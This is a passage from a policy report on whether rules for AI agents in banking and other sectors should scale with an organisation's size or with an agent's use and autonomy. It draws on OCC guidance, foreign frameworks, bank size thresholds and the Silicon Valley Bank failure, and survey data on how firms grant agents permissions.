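That example reverses the priorities of the April guidance. The simple payment agent would probably fall outside the April definition of a model because it follows fixed rules, yet the OCC now uses it to illustrate high risk. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, makes a similar argument in a comment letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The letter describes a bank that uses one AI model to draft research summaries, recommend credit decisions to a human underwriter and make payments. If the bank set controls by the type of technology, all three uses would get the same controls, which would be too strict for drafting or too loose for payments.

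Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI. They include the effect on customers and the bank's finances, reversibility, autonomy, data sensitivity, the scope of the agent's permissions and its connections to other systems. The bank may assess these factors before deployment and again after a material change.

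Suppose a bank lets an agent send wire transfers of up to $50,000 without approval. The agent would rank high on several of these factors. If the bank instead required an employee to send each transfer, it could reasonably put the agent in a lower risk class without changing the underlying model.

The OCC also provides a sample method for sorting uses into risk tiers and sample definitions of the tiers, but banks don't have to adopt them. A bank could, for example, put agents that only read records in its lowest tier and agents that send money outside the bank in its highest.

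The OCC distinguishes prior approval from live monitoring much as other frameworks do, but adds that the person monitoring needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, as Morrison Foerster explain. The amount of human involvement may depend on a use's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume.

A bank's size is most likely to matter through its operating volume, since a bank with few transfers can more easily have an employee approve each one. But a small bank that processes payments for technology companies could handle as many transfers as a large bank, so an examiner would do better to ask for the number of transfers than to infer it from the bank's assets.

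### What the OCC leaves to bank size

In the OCC's framework, size mainly affects how examiners do their work. The OCC tells them to use judgment and consider the bank's size, complexity and risk profile. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the same applies to community banks, whose examinations should also be proportionate to the consequences, autonomy and complexity of their AI uses.

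These instructions leave open what a small bank may do differently. Suppose a $2 billion bank and a $200 billion bank use the same AI agent to send wire transfers, with the same transfer limit and volume. A wrong transfer would affect a customer the same way at either bank, so there is little reason to require approval at only one. The evidence each bank provides could reasonably differ. An examiner might expect the larger bank to have a separate testing team and automated monitoring, but accept an outside consultant's test and a manager's daily checks at the smaller one.

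If a smaller bank has less capital to absorb an error, it could reasonably set a lower maximum payment than a larger bank, and so give its agents less autonomy.

The OCC words the framework cautiously, writing that controls "could" increase and that a higher-risk use "may" warrant more oversight. Newsroom America notes that the document creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. But banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not legally binding, according to Schroeder (2026) in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. A community bank that uses one agent might therefore work through all sixteen components of the framework to be safe, including some that matter little for that agent.

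### State examiners and vendors

State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use. Two similar community banks could therefore face different questions about the same agent because one has a national charter and the other a state charter.

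Small banks also have limited control over the agents they buy. Many depend on a core service provider, a company that runs their basic account and transaction systems, and the provider may add an agent to those systems as a new feature. The bank can restrict the agent's permissions if the provider allows it, but may be unable to inspect the model or test it independently.

In September 2026, four federal agencies sought comment on proposed guidance about managing the risks of outside vendors and issued a statement on community banks' engagement with core providers, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Guidance on vendors can matter more to small banks than guidance on building models, because small banks are less likely to build them.

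Shared materials can also reduce the fixed cost of supervision. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes an AI lexicon and a risk management framework that the US Treasury issued in February 2026, the first two of six planned resources. A bank with one compliance officer can adapt such a document more cheaply than it can write its own, though it still has to decide which payments its agent may send.

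### How other countries handle proportionality

The UK, Canada, Singapore and the European Union (EU) also match controls to risk, but they differ in which institutions they cover and what they measure. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority applies its model risk statement, SS1/23, to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These are mostly larger banks. The statement does not cover a lender that uses standard capital formulas, even if that lender relies heavily on models to approve loans.

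Under SS1/23, a covered bank assigns its models to tiers by materiality and complexity. Materiality can depend on the value of the business that a model affects or the number of customers it applies to. These measures reflect the size of the model's effect rather than the size of the bank, so a model at a small bank may affect every customer while one at a much larger bank is minor.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, covers federally regulated banks and insurers of all sizes and includes AI in its definition of a model. OSFI finalized the guideline in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. Each institution adapts its overall program to its size, complexity and risk profile, then gives each model a risk rating that determines how closely to control it. The model's autonomy and its impact on customers can both affect the rating.

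The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover AI agents. An institution would assess each use of AI by its impact, complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Reliance includes how much the AI can do without human involvement, so it resembles the OCC's transfer of agency.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a binding law that has applied since January 2025. It covers technology risk in general, so it applies to AI agents as software. Financial firms must apply its rules in proportion to their size, risk profile and complexity. DORA exempts microenterprises (fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets) from some duties, including the duty to give responsibility for technology risk to a sufficiently independent control function. Hardly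 any bank is small enough to qualify, but a small payments company could be.

| Guidance or law | Institutions covered | What controls depend on | Treatment of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, April 2026 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Materiality and model risk | Excluded |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Banks the OCC supervises | Consequences, agency and oversight, with examinations tailored to size | Included |
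| UK SS1/23 | Banks with approved internal capital models | Each model's materiality and complexity | No separate treatment |
| Canada's E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Each model's risk rating, within a program scaled to the institution | Covered as AI models |
| Singapore's 2025 proposal | All financial institutions | Impact, complexity and reliance | Included |
| EU's DORA | Most financial firms | Firm's size, risk and complexity, with relief for microenterprises | Covered as software |

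Only the US guidance ties model risk management to an asset figure. Canada and Singapore include every institution but don't require the same of each one, because an institution with only a few low-risk uses has few demanding controls to apply. Even a small institution, however, must assess its uses to find out whether they are low-risk. An asset threshold spares most small institutions that work but can leave a dangerous use at one of them uncovered.

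### Whether banks have to guess

Critics of the April guidance focused on its failure to address agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the guidance does not settle who governs them, and asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. Banks had to look for hints in other documents, such as a broader OCC report on banking risks. In May 2026, the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* interpreted that report as a sign that guidance was coming.

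The agencies had also promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". An undated article by the vendor CIMCON, *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, says the request was still to come and had no published timeline. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. The OCC's November framework is guidance for examiners, so it doesn't replace the request, which would collect banks' experience before the agencies decide what to expect of them.

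Supervisors mainly reply that detailed guidance could discourage useful technology or soon become outdated. Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying that guidance "should not be a barrier" to new tools. She also favors lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). The OCC supports agents as one way for banks of all sizes to stay competitive, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*. It also plans to update its framework regularly.

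Another reply is that agents are supervised even without specific guidance. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* points out that the April guidance itself tells banks to use their existing risk management practices to choose controls for tools outside its scope. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

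The replies make a convincing case that a bank cannot legally excuse sending a customer's money to the wrong account by blaming an agent, but they don't establish how much checking is enough. The OCC's framework now gives banks a sensible list of things to consider, yet two careful banks could follow it and set approval limits as far apart as $5,000 and $500,000.

This uncertainty is probably harder on small banks. A large bank can pay specialists to interpret each document and talk to examiners regularly, while a small bank may respond by avoiding agents or copying a vendor's default settings. A single national payment limit would be easier to follow but would suit few banks well. Published, anonymized examples of how examiners judged particular agents would reduce the guesswork without imposing one limit on every bank.

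### Deployers without examiners

The OCC's method of classification is easy to use outside banking. The hypothetical ten-person payments firm has $6 million in assets, a five-thousandth of the $30 billion threshold, but its agents send $3 billion a year. They deserve close control because of the consequences of a failure. The firm can reach that conclusion from its own payment records, without an examiner or a complex model.

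Some of the paperwork also transfers well. Morrison Foerster describes a record of an agent's intended and excluded uses, its permitted users, the systems it can reach, the actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. For an invoice agent, this record could fit on one page. It might allow the agent to pay known suppliers up to $2,000, forbid it to change bank details and name the manager who can shut the agent off.

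Independent challenge is harder for a business with one bookkeeper, but the 2011 guidance allowed developers and users to do some of the validation themselves if an independent party critically reviewed the work. A small company could adapt this by asking its outside accountant to test the agent with a few false invoices before it starts work and again whenever the vendor changes the model. This would be less thorough than a bank's validation, but it would test the company's actual settings.

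The lighter expectations for small banks are a weaker precedent. A community bank that skips an annual validation still has capital requirements, deposit insurance and examiners who can notice a problem and demand changes. A small business usually has none of these. The $30 billion threshold therefore doesn't show that such a business needs fewer controls, especially as it comes from guidance that excludes agents.

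Examiners also see many banks, so they can recognize a fault they have already found elsewhere. A business without examiners may discover such a fault only after it loses money. It can reasonably write shorter policies than a bank and review low-risk agents less often, but its size is no reason to let an agent send an irreversible payment that a bank would have a person approve.

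## What happens when other laws set duties by size?

Many laws set duties that begin, grow or disappear when an organization's assets, revenue or staff reach a threshold, whereas the $30 billion line in US model guidance creates no legal duty. Banking laws of this kind have a much longer record than any rule about AI agents. Economists have studied how banks respond to these laws, and in 2023 a bank failed after Congress had raised one of the main thresholds.

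### Why lawmakers use size thresholds

Laws that set duties by size usually do so because complying with a rule has fixed costs, which are a heavier burden for a small organization, as annual model validation would be for a community bank. The government has fixed costs too. Stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession, are expensive for supervisors as well as banks and may do less good at small banks, according to *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026).

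Enforcement staff are also scarce. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law on automated decisions, set aside $46,190 for the state's law department in the first fiscal year, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. An agency with so few people cannot inspect every business in the state. If the law exempts small businesses, the agency can concentrate on those whose failures would affect the most people.

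A large organization's failure can also do more damage. Marsh (2025) explains in *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* that a small bank's failure poses little risk to taxpayers, while a large bank's failure is more likely to require a government rescue to stop a panic or a sharp fall in lending. Small banks also tend to have simpler businesses.

Asset thresholds are easy to apply because banks already report their assets. A more precise definition might require new data and lead to arguments between banks and supervisors, and Marsh doubts that it would always classify banks much better. He compares two definitions of a community bank. One includes every bank with less than $10 billion in assets, and the other, from the FDIC, also depends on where a bank operates and what it does. In the 1980s the two definitions gave counts that differed by about 2,000 banks, but recently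 the difference was only 204.

Marsh concludes that asset thresholds may be the best compromise despite their flaws. That conclusion depends on a strong correlation between a bank's size and its activities, which may not exist for companies that use agents. A ten-person company can buy the same payments agent as a multinational and give the agent access to clients' bank accounts.

### How thresholds can fail

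Even among banks, size can be a poor measure of risk. Marsh points out that small banks may be more likely to fail because they depend on one region or one type of loan. Many failed in the 1980s after a fall in oil prices raised unemployment and lowered house prices in the southwestern United States. And some large banks run simple businesses that don't need elaborate supervision.

The oil-price failures also show that banks that are minor individually can matter collectively when the same shock hits many of them. Suppose a law on agents exempted 5,000 small firms, and each let an agent send up to $10,000 a day without approval. Together, their agents could send $50 million a day unreviewed, ten times as much as a large company with a $5 million daily limit. Very few firms would have serious errors on the same day if their errors were independent, but if they all used the same vendor's agent,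 one faulty update could affect every firm at once.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, acknowledges that most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized. Exemptions for small firms can therefore cover a large share of an economy.

A threshold also gives organizations a reason to stay below it. A company with 49 employees might delay hiring another if the fiftieth brought a costly new duty. Agents could make it easier to stay small, because a company can give them the work instead of hiring. Under a threshold based on staff, a company could hand more and more decisions to agents and still count as small.

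### Silicon Valley Bank

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on US banks with more than $50 billion in assets. They had to hold more capital to absorb losses, keep more cash and easily sold assets, and undergo regular stress tests. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep some of the stricter rules for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

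The Federal Reserve and other regulators then sorted large banks into four categories. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets generally went into the category with the lightest requirements, in which supervisors run a stress test every two years instead of every year. The regulators also considered features such as short-term funding and international activity, but Siedlarek and Wang write that total assets mattered most for most banks.

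Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology startups and their investors. The group that owned it grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

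On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. With about $209 billion in assets, SVB was below the main threshold, though the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review notes that the bank's size had already brought it under some heightened standards. When it failed, the bank also had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

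The panic spread to other banks. Regulators closed Signature Bank in New York two days later, and the government guaranteed even the uninsured deposits at both banks. The Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending program. First Republic Bank, which had also lost many of its deposits, failed on May 1. The FDIC later imposed a special charge on other banks to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, which it estimated at about $16 billion.

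The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks after SVB failed. It found that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little about those they identified. In its *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve blamed the way it had tailored its rules after the 2018 law, along with a shift in policy that had made supervisors less assertive.

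According to the review, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023) but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Federal Reserve staff estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. It would have had to fix the shortfall or explain it to supervisors three months before the run.

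Defenders of the 2018 law can reply that management and supervision mattered more. Supervisors already had the authority to make SVB fix its problems, but they used it too slowly. An annual stress test might not have helped, because the main scenario in 2022 was a severe recession with short-term interest rates near zero, whereas SVB's bonds lost value because rates rose. The influence of the less assertive policy is also hard to measure. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls the review's conclusions on this point its most interesting but most nebulous.

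The reply is persuasive about what caused the failure, but it doesn't show that total assets are a good measure of risk. The bank was dangerous because it had grown very quickly, held long-term bonds and relied on uninsured deposits. Its financial reports showed all of this, and none of it depended on whether the bank had $209 billion or $251 billion in assets. Two other banks below the main threshold, Signature with about $110 billion and First Republic with about $230 billion, also failed. All three failures came within two months, and the banks had about $550 billion in assets between them.

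SVB grew past $100 billion rather than staying small to avoid regulation, but it grew faster than its new duties took effect. It crossed that threshold in 2021 and would not have had its first supervisory stress test until 2024. A company's use of agents can change even faster. A manager could raise an agent's payment limit tenfold in a minute, while a legal test based on last year's revenue or staff would show no change for months.

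### Banks that stay below the line

Better evidence of avoidance comes from the sizes of banks in general. Under Dodd-Frank, some duties began at $10 billion in assets and others at $50 billion. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that banks had to run annual stress tests and publish the results once they had exceeded $10 billion for four consecutive quarters. It also found banks bunching just below $10 billion.

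*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) uses the same pattern to estimate what the rules cost. Without a regulatory threshold, the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases. If a duty begins at $10 billion, some banks that would have grown slightly past that size will stay just below it, forming a cluster. The more a duty costs, the more growth a bank will give up to avoid it, so the size of the cluster indicates the cost.

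The economists treated the rules as a tax on profit that increases at each threshold. They estimated the tax at 0.41% of annual profit at $10 billion in assets and another 0.11% at $50 billion. At the average annual profit of 1.6% of assets, a $50 billion bank would earn $800 million and pay about $4.16 million a year in regulatory costs, enough to cover the salaries of 52 compliance officers.

With the same figures, the rules would cost a bank with slightly more than $10 billion in assets about $656,000 a year. A bank with $10.02 billion could avoid that cost by selling $20 million of its assets, which would reduce its annual profit by about $320,000. A $15 billion bank would have to give up about $80 million in profit to save roughly $1 million, so it has no reason to shrink.

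Several checks support this interpretation. There were no clusters before Dodd-Frank, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion, round numbers that trigger no new duties. The clusters also shrank after the 2018 law. The estimated costs are well below those that banks reported in surveys, perhaps because banks that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate. But the method measures only what the rules cost banks, not whether they prevent crises.

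Siedlarek and Wang tested the newer thresholds with quarterly data from 2016 to 2023. Before regulators removed the $50 billion threshold, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below it. Afterward, the bunching declined and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. The difference makes sense because a bank that reaches $100 billion faces stress tests and liquidity rules for the first time, while at $250 billion most of its existing duties become stricter.

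The new thresholds did not stop banks from growing. Five banks grew past $100 billion after the change, compared with four before, and four grew past $250 billion, compared with two. There are too few banks here to conclude much, and both inflation and pandemic-era deposits were making banks larger at the time.

Inflation alone can push a bank over a fixed asset threshold. If prices rise by 25%, a bank with $85 billion in assets can reach $106 billion without doing any more business in real terms. In June 2026, bank trade groups asked the Federal Reserve to raise its thresholds to reflect growth and inflation since 2019 and to adjust them automatically from then on (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). These changes would stop banks from crossing a threshold merely because prices had risen, but total assets would still be a poor measure of risk.

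Bunching also harms the people the rules are meant to protect. A bank that shrinks from $10.02 billion to $9.99 billion escapes the duties without becoming any safer. Duties that increase gradually with size reduce the incentive to shrink, and a law about agents could avoid much of the problem by basing duties on what an agent is allowed to do. A company that lowered its agent's payment limit to stay below a threshold would then also reduce the possible loss.

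### Relief for small and mid-sized firms in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes its most demanding duties on high-risk AI systems, which it identifies largely by their use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these uses. The Act places most of these duties on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Deployers have fewer duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

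The Act already gave some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, extended much of it to small mid-caps. *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), from the technology trade group ACT, describes small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover.

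Most of the relief concerns paperwork. An SME or small mid-cap that provides a high-risk system may submit its technical documentation on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. Providers may also scale their quality management (the procedures they use to design, test and monitor a system) to their size, but they must still reach the level of protection the Act requires. A 20-person company that makes hiring software could have one employee run the tests and sign them off, where a large company would have a department, but the software must meet the same standard.

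SMEs may also follow some parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way, which the Act previously allowed only for microenterprises. Small mid-caps can't do this. SMEs with partner or linked companies can't either, so a large group can't qualify through a small subsidiary.

Legislators said they included mid-sized firms because those firms face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs and had been moving abruptly into the rules for large companies as they grew. The second reason describes the same problem that bank economists found at $10 billion. With the extension, a firm takes on fewer new duties when it hires its 250th employee, but some of the increase now comes at 750 employees.

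The relief also covers penalties. For most violations, a large company faces a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with €120 million in turnover now faces at most €3.6 million instead of €15 million. The extension does not apply to prohibited practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways, for which the Act sets higher fines. The lower maximum benefits deployers as well as providers, because both can incur these fines.

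None of this lets a small company give an AI system more autonomy. If a company with eight employees uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants, it needs human oversight just as a large employer does. The Act even requires a form of prior approval for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. At least two people must generally confirm an identification separately before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control, but none for small organizations.

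The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit will not apply until December 2, 2027, so nobody yet knows how much the simplified documents will save or whether assessors will miss problems because of them.

### Colorado drops its small-business exemption

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required deployers to run risk management programs and assess the impact of high-risk systems. It exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from many of these duties if they did not train the system on their own data. The state repealed the law before it took effect. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the replacement, signed on May 14, 2026, has no exemption for small deployers.

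The new law applies when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision about a person, in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

A landlord with two employees and a landlord with 10,000 apartments have the same duties when they use an agent to screen tenants. Each must tell applicants about the agent beforehand and keep records for three years. If the agent's score contributes to a rejection, the landlord has 30 days to explain the decision and the agent's role in it. The applicant can then ask the landlord to correct inaccurate data and have a person reconsider the decision.

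The exemption was easier to drop because the duties had become lighter. Posting a notice and adapting a standard letter costs a small landlord far less than running a risk management program. Lower fixed costs weaken one of the main reasons for a size threshold. The rejected applicant also needs an explanation regardless of the landlord's size.

Size may still matter in practice, because deployers must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A business with two employees could argue that fully reviewing every rejected application would cost too much. A large business would find that harder to argue, although it might have thousands of requests. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the underlying evidence and not simply default to the system's output, which is a demanding standard for an owner who also chose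 the software.

The law places little direct limit on an agent's autonomy because it doesn't require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. An agent could reject every applicant by itself, and review would come only after someone asked for it. By the time an applicant wins on review, someone else may have rented the apartment.

### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both laws place additional duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

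Computing power determines which developers the laws cover. All covered developers must publish certain information about their models, and those above the revenue line must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

New York originally set its threshold at $100 million in spending on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a 2026 amendment replaced that threshold with California's revenue figure and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

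The change could matter for a new developer that has raised a lot of money but sold little. If it spent $2 billion on computing power and earned $100 million, it would have been above the original line but would be below the new one. Its model could be as dangerous as an established company's. The developer would still have to publish the basic information, but it would not need the full framework until its revenue grew. But revenue is easier to verify than spending on computing power, and a developer operating in both states now has one test to apply.

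Neither law sets duties for ordinary deployers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law. Even a retailer with $250 billion in revenue could let an agent based on someone else's model send payments without approval and have no duties under that law, because it didn't train the model.

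| Law | Size threshold | Who it affects | What it changes | Effect on permitted autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus | SME and small mid-cap limits | Providers for paperwork, providers and deployers for fines | Documentation, quality management and maximum fines | None |
| Colorado's 2026 law | None | All covered deployers have the same duties | Nothing formally, though cost can limit human review | None before a decision |
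| California's SB 53 | $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks and reporting | None for deployers |
| New York's RAISE Act | $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks and reporting | None for deployers |

### Rules that classify by use

The EU and Colorado AI laws both start with what a system is used for. Suppose a recruitment firm with eight employees uses an agent to reject 50,000 job applicants a year, while a manufacturer with 20,000 employees uses one to book meeting rooms. A rule based on number of employees would put its strictest duties on the manufacturer. Colorado's law covers the recruitment firm's agent and excludes routine scheduling, so its duties match the possible harm to outsiders much better.

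Classification by use has its own drawbacks, similar to those Marsh describes for precise definitions of banks. A company can easily count its employees, but it may need a lawyer to decide whether an agent's score "materially influenced" a decision. Colorado's attorney general may issue rules and examples to clarify the phrase. These would probably help a small firm more than a large one that already employs lawyers.

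A use category can also be too broad to distinguish levels of autonomy. Colorado's definition covers an agent that rejects applicants without human review, but it also covers a score that a manager weighs alongside other evidence, if the score affects the outcome. Both deployers have essentially the same duties, even though the first has granted far more autonomy. The OCC's framework for banks comes closer to making this distinction because its criteria include how far a bank has handed over a decision or action, as well as what the decision is about.

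Lists of uses can also leave out serious risks. An agent that pays suppliers doesn't decide whether anyone gets a job, a home or a loan, so it would generally fall outside both the EU's high-risk categories and Colorado's law. The hypothetical ten-person payments firm could send $3 billion a year through such an agent without taking on duties under either law, and its $4 million in revenue would also keep it below most size thresholds.

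## Do smaller organizations allow agents more and supervise them less?

A law that exempts small firms is riskier if those firms also give their agents the most freedom. Official statistics make it very likely that small firms use fewer agents than large ones. One vendor's survey suggests that they give each agent wider permissions, but it includes no figures. Most of the evidence that they supervise agents less is about computer security in general, and some of the evidence about agents suggests the opposite.

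### How many small organizations use agents

Statistical offices mostly ask about AI in general rather than agents, and large firms are well ahead. According to the OECD (2026), a group of mostly wealthy countries, 52.0% of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 17.4% of small ones. *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from the international small-business council ICSB, gives figures of 30.4% and 7% for 2023. The gap grew by 11 percentage points, but small firms were catching up in relative terms, since large firms were about four times as likely to use AI in 2023 and three times as likely in 2025.

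Some national surveys show a narrower gap. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. In June 2026, ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 49% of businesses with at least 250 staff used AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) notes that in a second US survey the smaller size groups were more alike, especially in their use of language models.

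A firm that uses AI may not use agents, though. Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* describes a survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms. The survey classed 76% of AI users as novices with basic tools for isolated functions, even though the sample leaned toward digitally advanced firms. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 UK businesses in early 2025. Only 16% used AI, and 7% of those used agents, which is about 1% of all businesses. The sample included 59 businesses that used agents, too few to compare reliably by size. Few of the people DSIT interviewed at length knew the term "agentic AI", so some businesses may have had an agent in their software without reporting it.

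The closest official figure comes from the CSO, Ireland's statistics office. It found that 6.2% of all enterprises and 29% of large ones used AI in 2025 to automate workflows or assist with decisions, as Fox reports in *More than 20% of businesses in Ireland used AI in 2025*. This category includes software that only makes recommendations, so it is an imperfect count of agents, but the difference is large.

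LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, received 1,340 responses to a public survey about agents in November and December 2025 (*State of Agent Engineering*). Of the respondents at organizations with more than 10,000 staff, 67% had agents in production (in real use rather than in testing), compared with 50% at organizations with fewer than 100. The respondents' organizations are not typical, since 63% of respondents worked in technology and people who build agents are the most likely to answer. A company with 10,000 staff also has many teams, and a respondent there could answer yes if only one team had an agent in production.

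Among firms that use AI, small ones may rely on it more heavily. In the ONS survey, 17% of AI-using businesses with fewer than ten staff said they used it extensively, compared with 9% of those with at least 250. Large businesses were much more likely to be unsure, which may have lowered their figure. In DSIT's AI survey, an average of 38% of staff used AI at adopting firms with five to nine employees, compared with 20% at large adopters. At those rates, a firm of eight would have about three AI users and a company of 1,000 would have 200. The large company would have far more AI use to supervise, but a failure could disrupt a greater share of the small firm's work.

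### Permissions by size

Surveys rarely compare the permissions that firms of different sizes give their agents. LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024) did so in a survey of more than 1,300 professionals, about half of them at companies with fewer than 100 people. Very few respondents let their agents read, write and delete freely. Most teams either limited agents to reading or required a person's approval for significant actions such as writing and deleting. Companies with at least 2,000 employees relied heavily on read-only access, which would let an agent list the invoices that are due but not pay them. LangChain published no percentages by company size for this question, so we can't tell how much large and small companies differed.

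The survey is also two years old, and agents have become much more capable since. By late 2025 the largest companies seemed to be letting agents deal with outsiders. In LangChain's later survey, 24.7% of respondents at organizations with more than 10,000 staff named customer service as their main use of agents, close to the 26.5% for all respondents.

Regulation could explain part of any difference in permissions. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, another vendor survey, 42% of regulated enterprises planned to add oversight features such as approvals, compared with 16% of unregulated ones. These figures cover plans rather than current practice, and firms that already require approvals have no need to add them. But if large companies are more often banks or insurers, comparing companies by size alone will make an effect of regulation look like an effect of size. A ten-person payments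 firm may face stricter rules than a retailer with 1,000 staff.

### Experience and default settings

Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code show what people do rather than what they report, but don't identify the size of the user's organization. The data suggest that approval is often a formality. Users approve 97% of permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

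More experienced users allow agents more, and the most experienced choose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. Human involvement also varies with the difficulty of the task. Anthropic found some form of it in 87% of actions by its customers' agents on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work.

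A large organization could be more permissive than a small one. Suppose a software company has 200 developers who are experienced with the agent, a startup has five who are new to it, and each developer runs one session a day. At Anthropic's rates, about 80 of the company's daily sessions would run with full automatic approval, compared with one of the startup's. The company's share of such sessions would also be higher, because its developers have used the agent for longer.

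Default settings, however, may lead smaller organizations to give agents more autonomy. When Anthropic made its automated check the default for individual and Team plans, Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. A small firm on a Team plan therefore got more autonomy by default sooner than a large company on an Enterprise plan. This didn't necessarily make the small firm less safe, because the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tests. A customer's plan is also a rough guide to its size, and some sizable organizations chose the same setting. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 of its employees, and a team at Adobe uses it to maintain pricing pages for more than 90 countries.

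### Who watches the agents

Official figures on supervision mostly cover computer security in general. DSIT surveyed 2,112 UK businesses about security between August and December 2025, grouping them as micro (fewer than 10 staff), small (10 to 49), medium (50 to 249) and large.

| Share of UK businesses with | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
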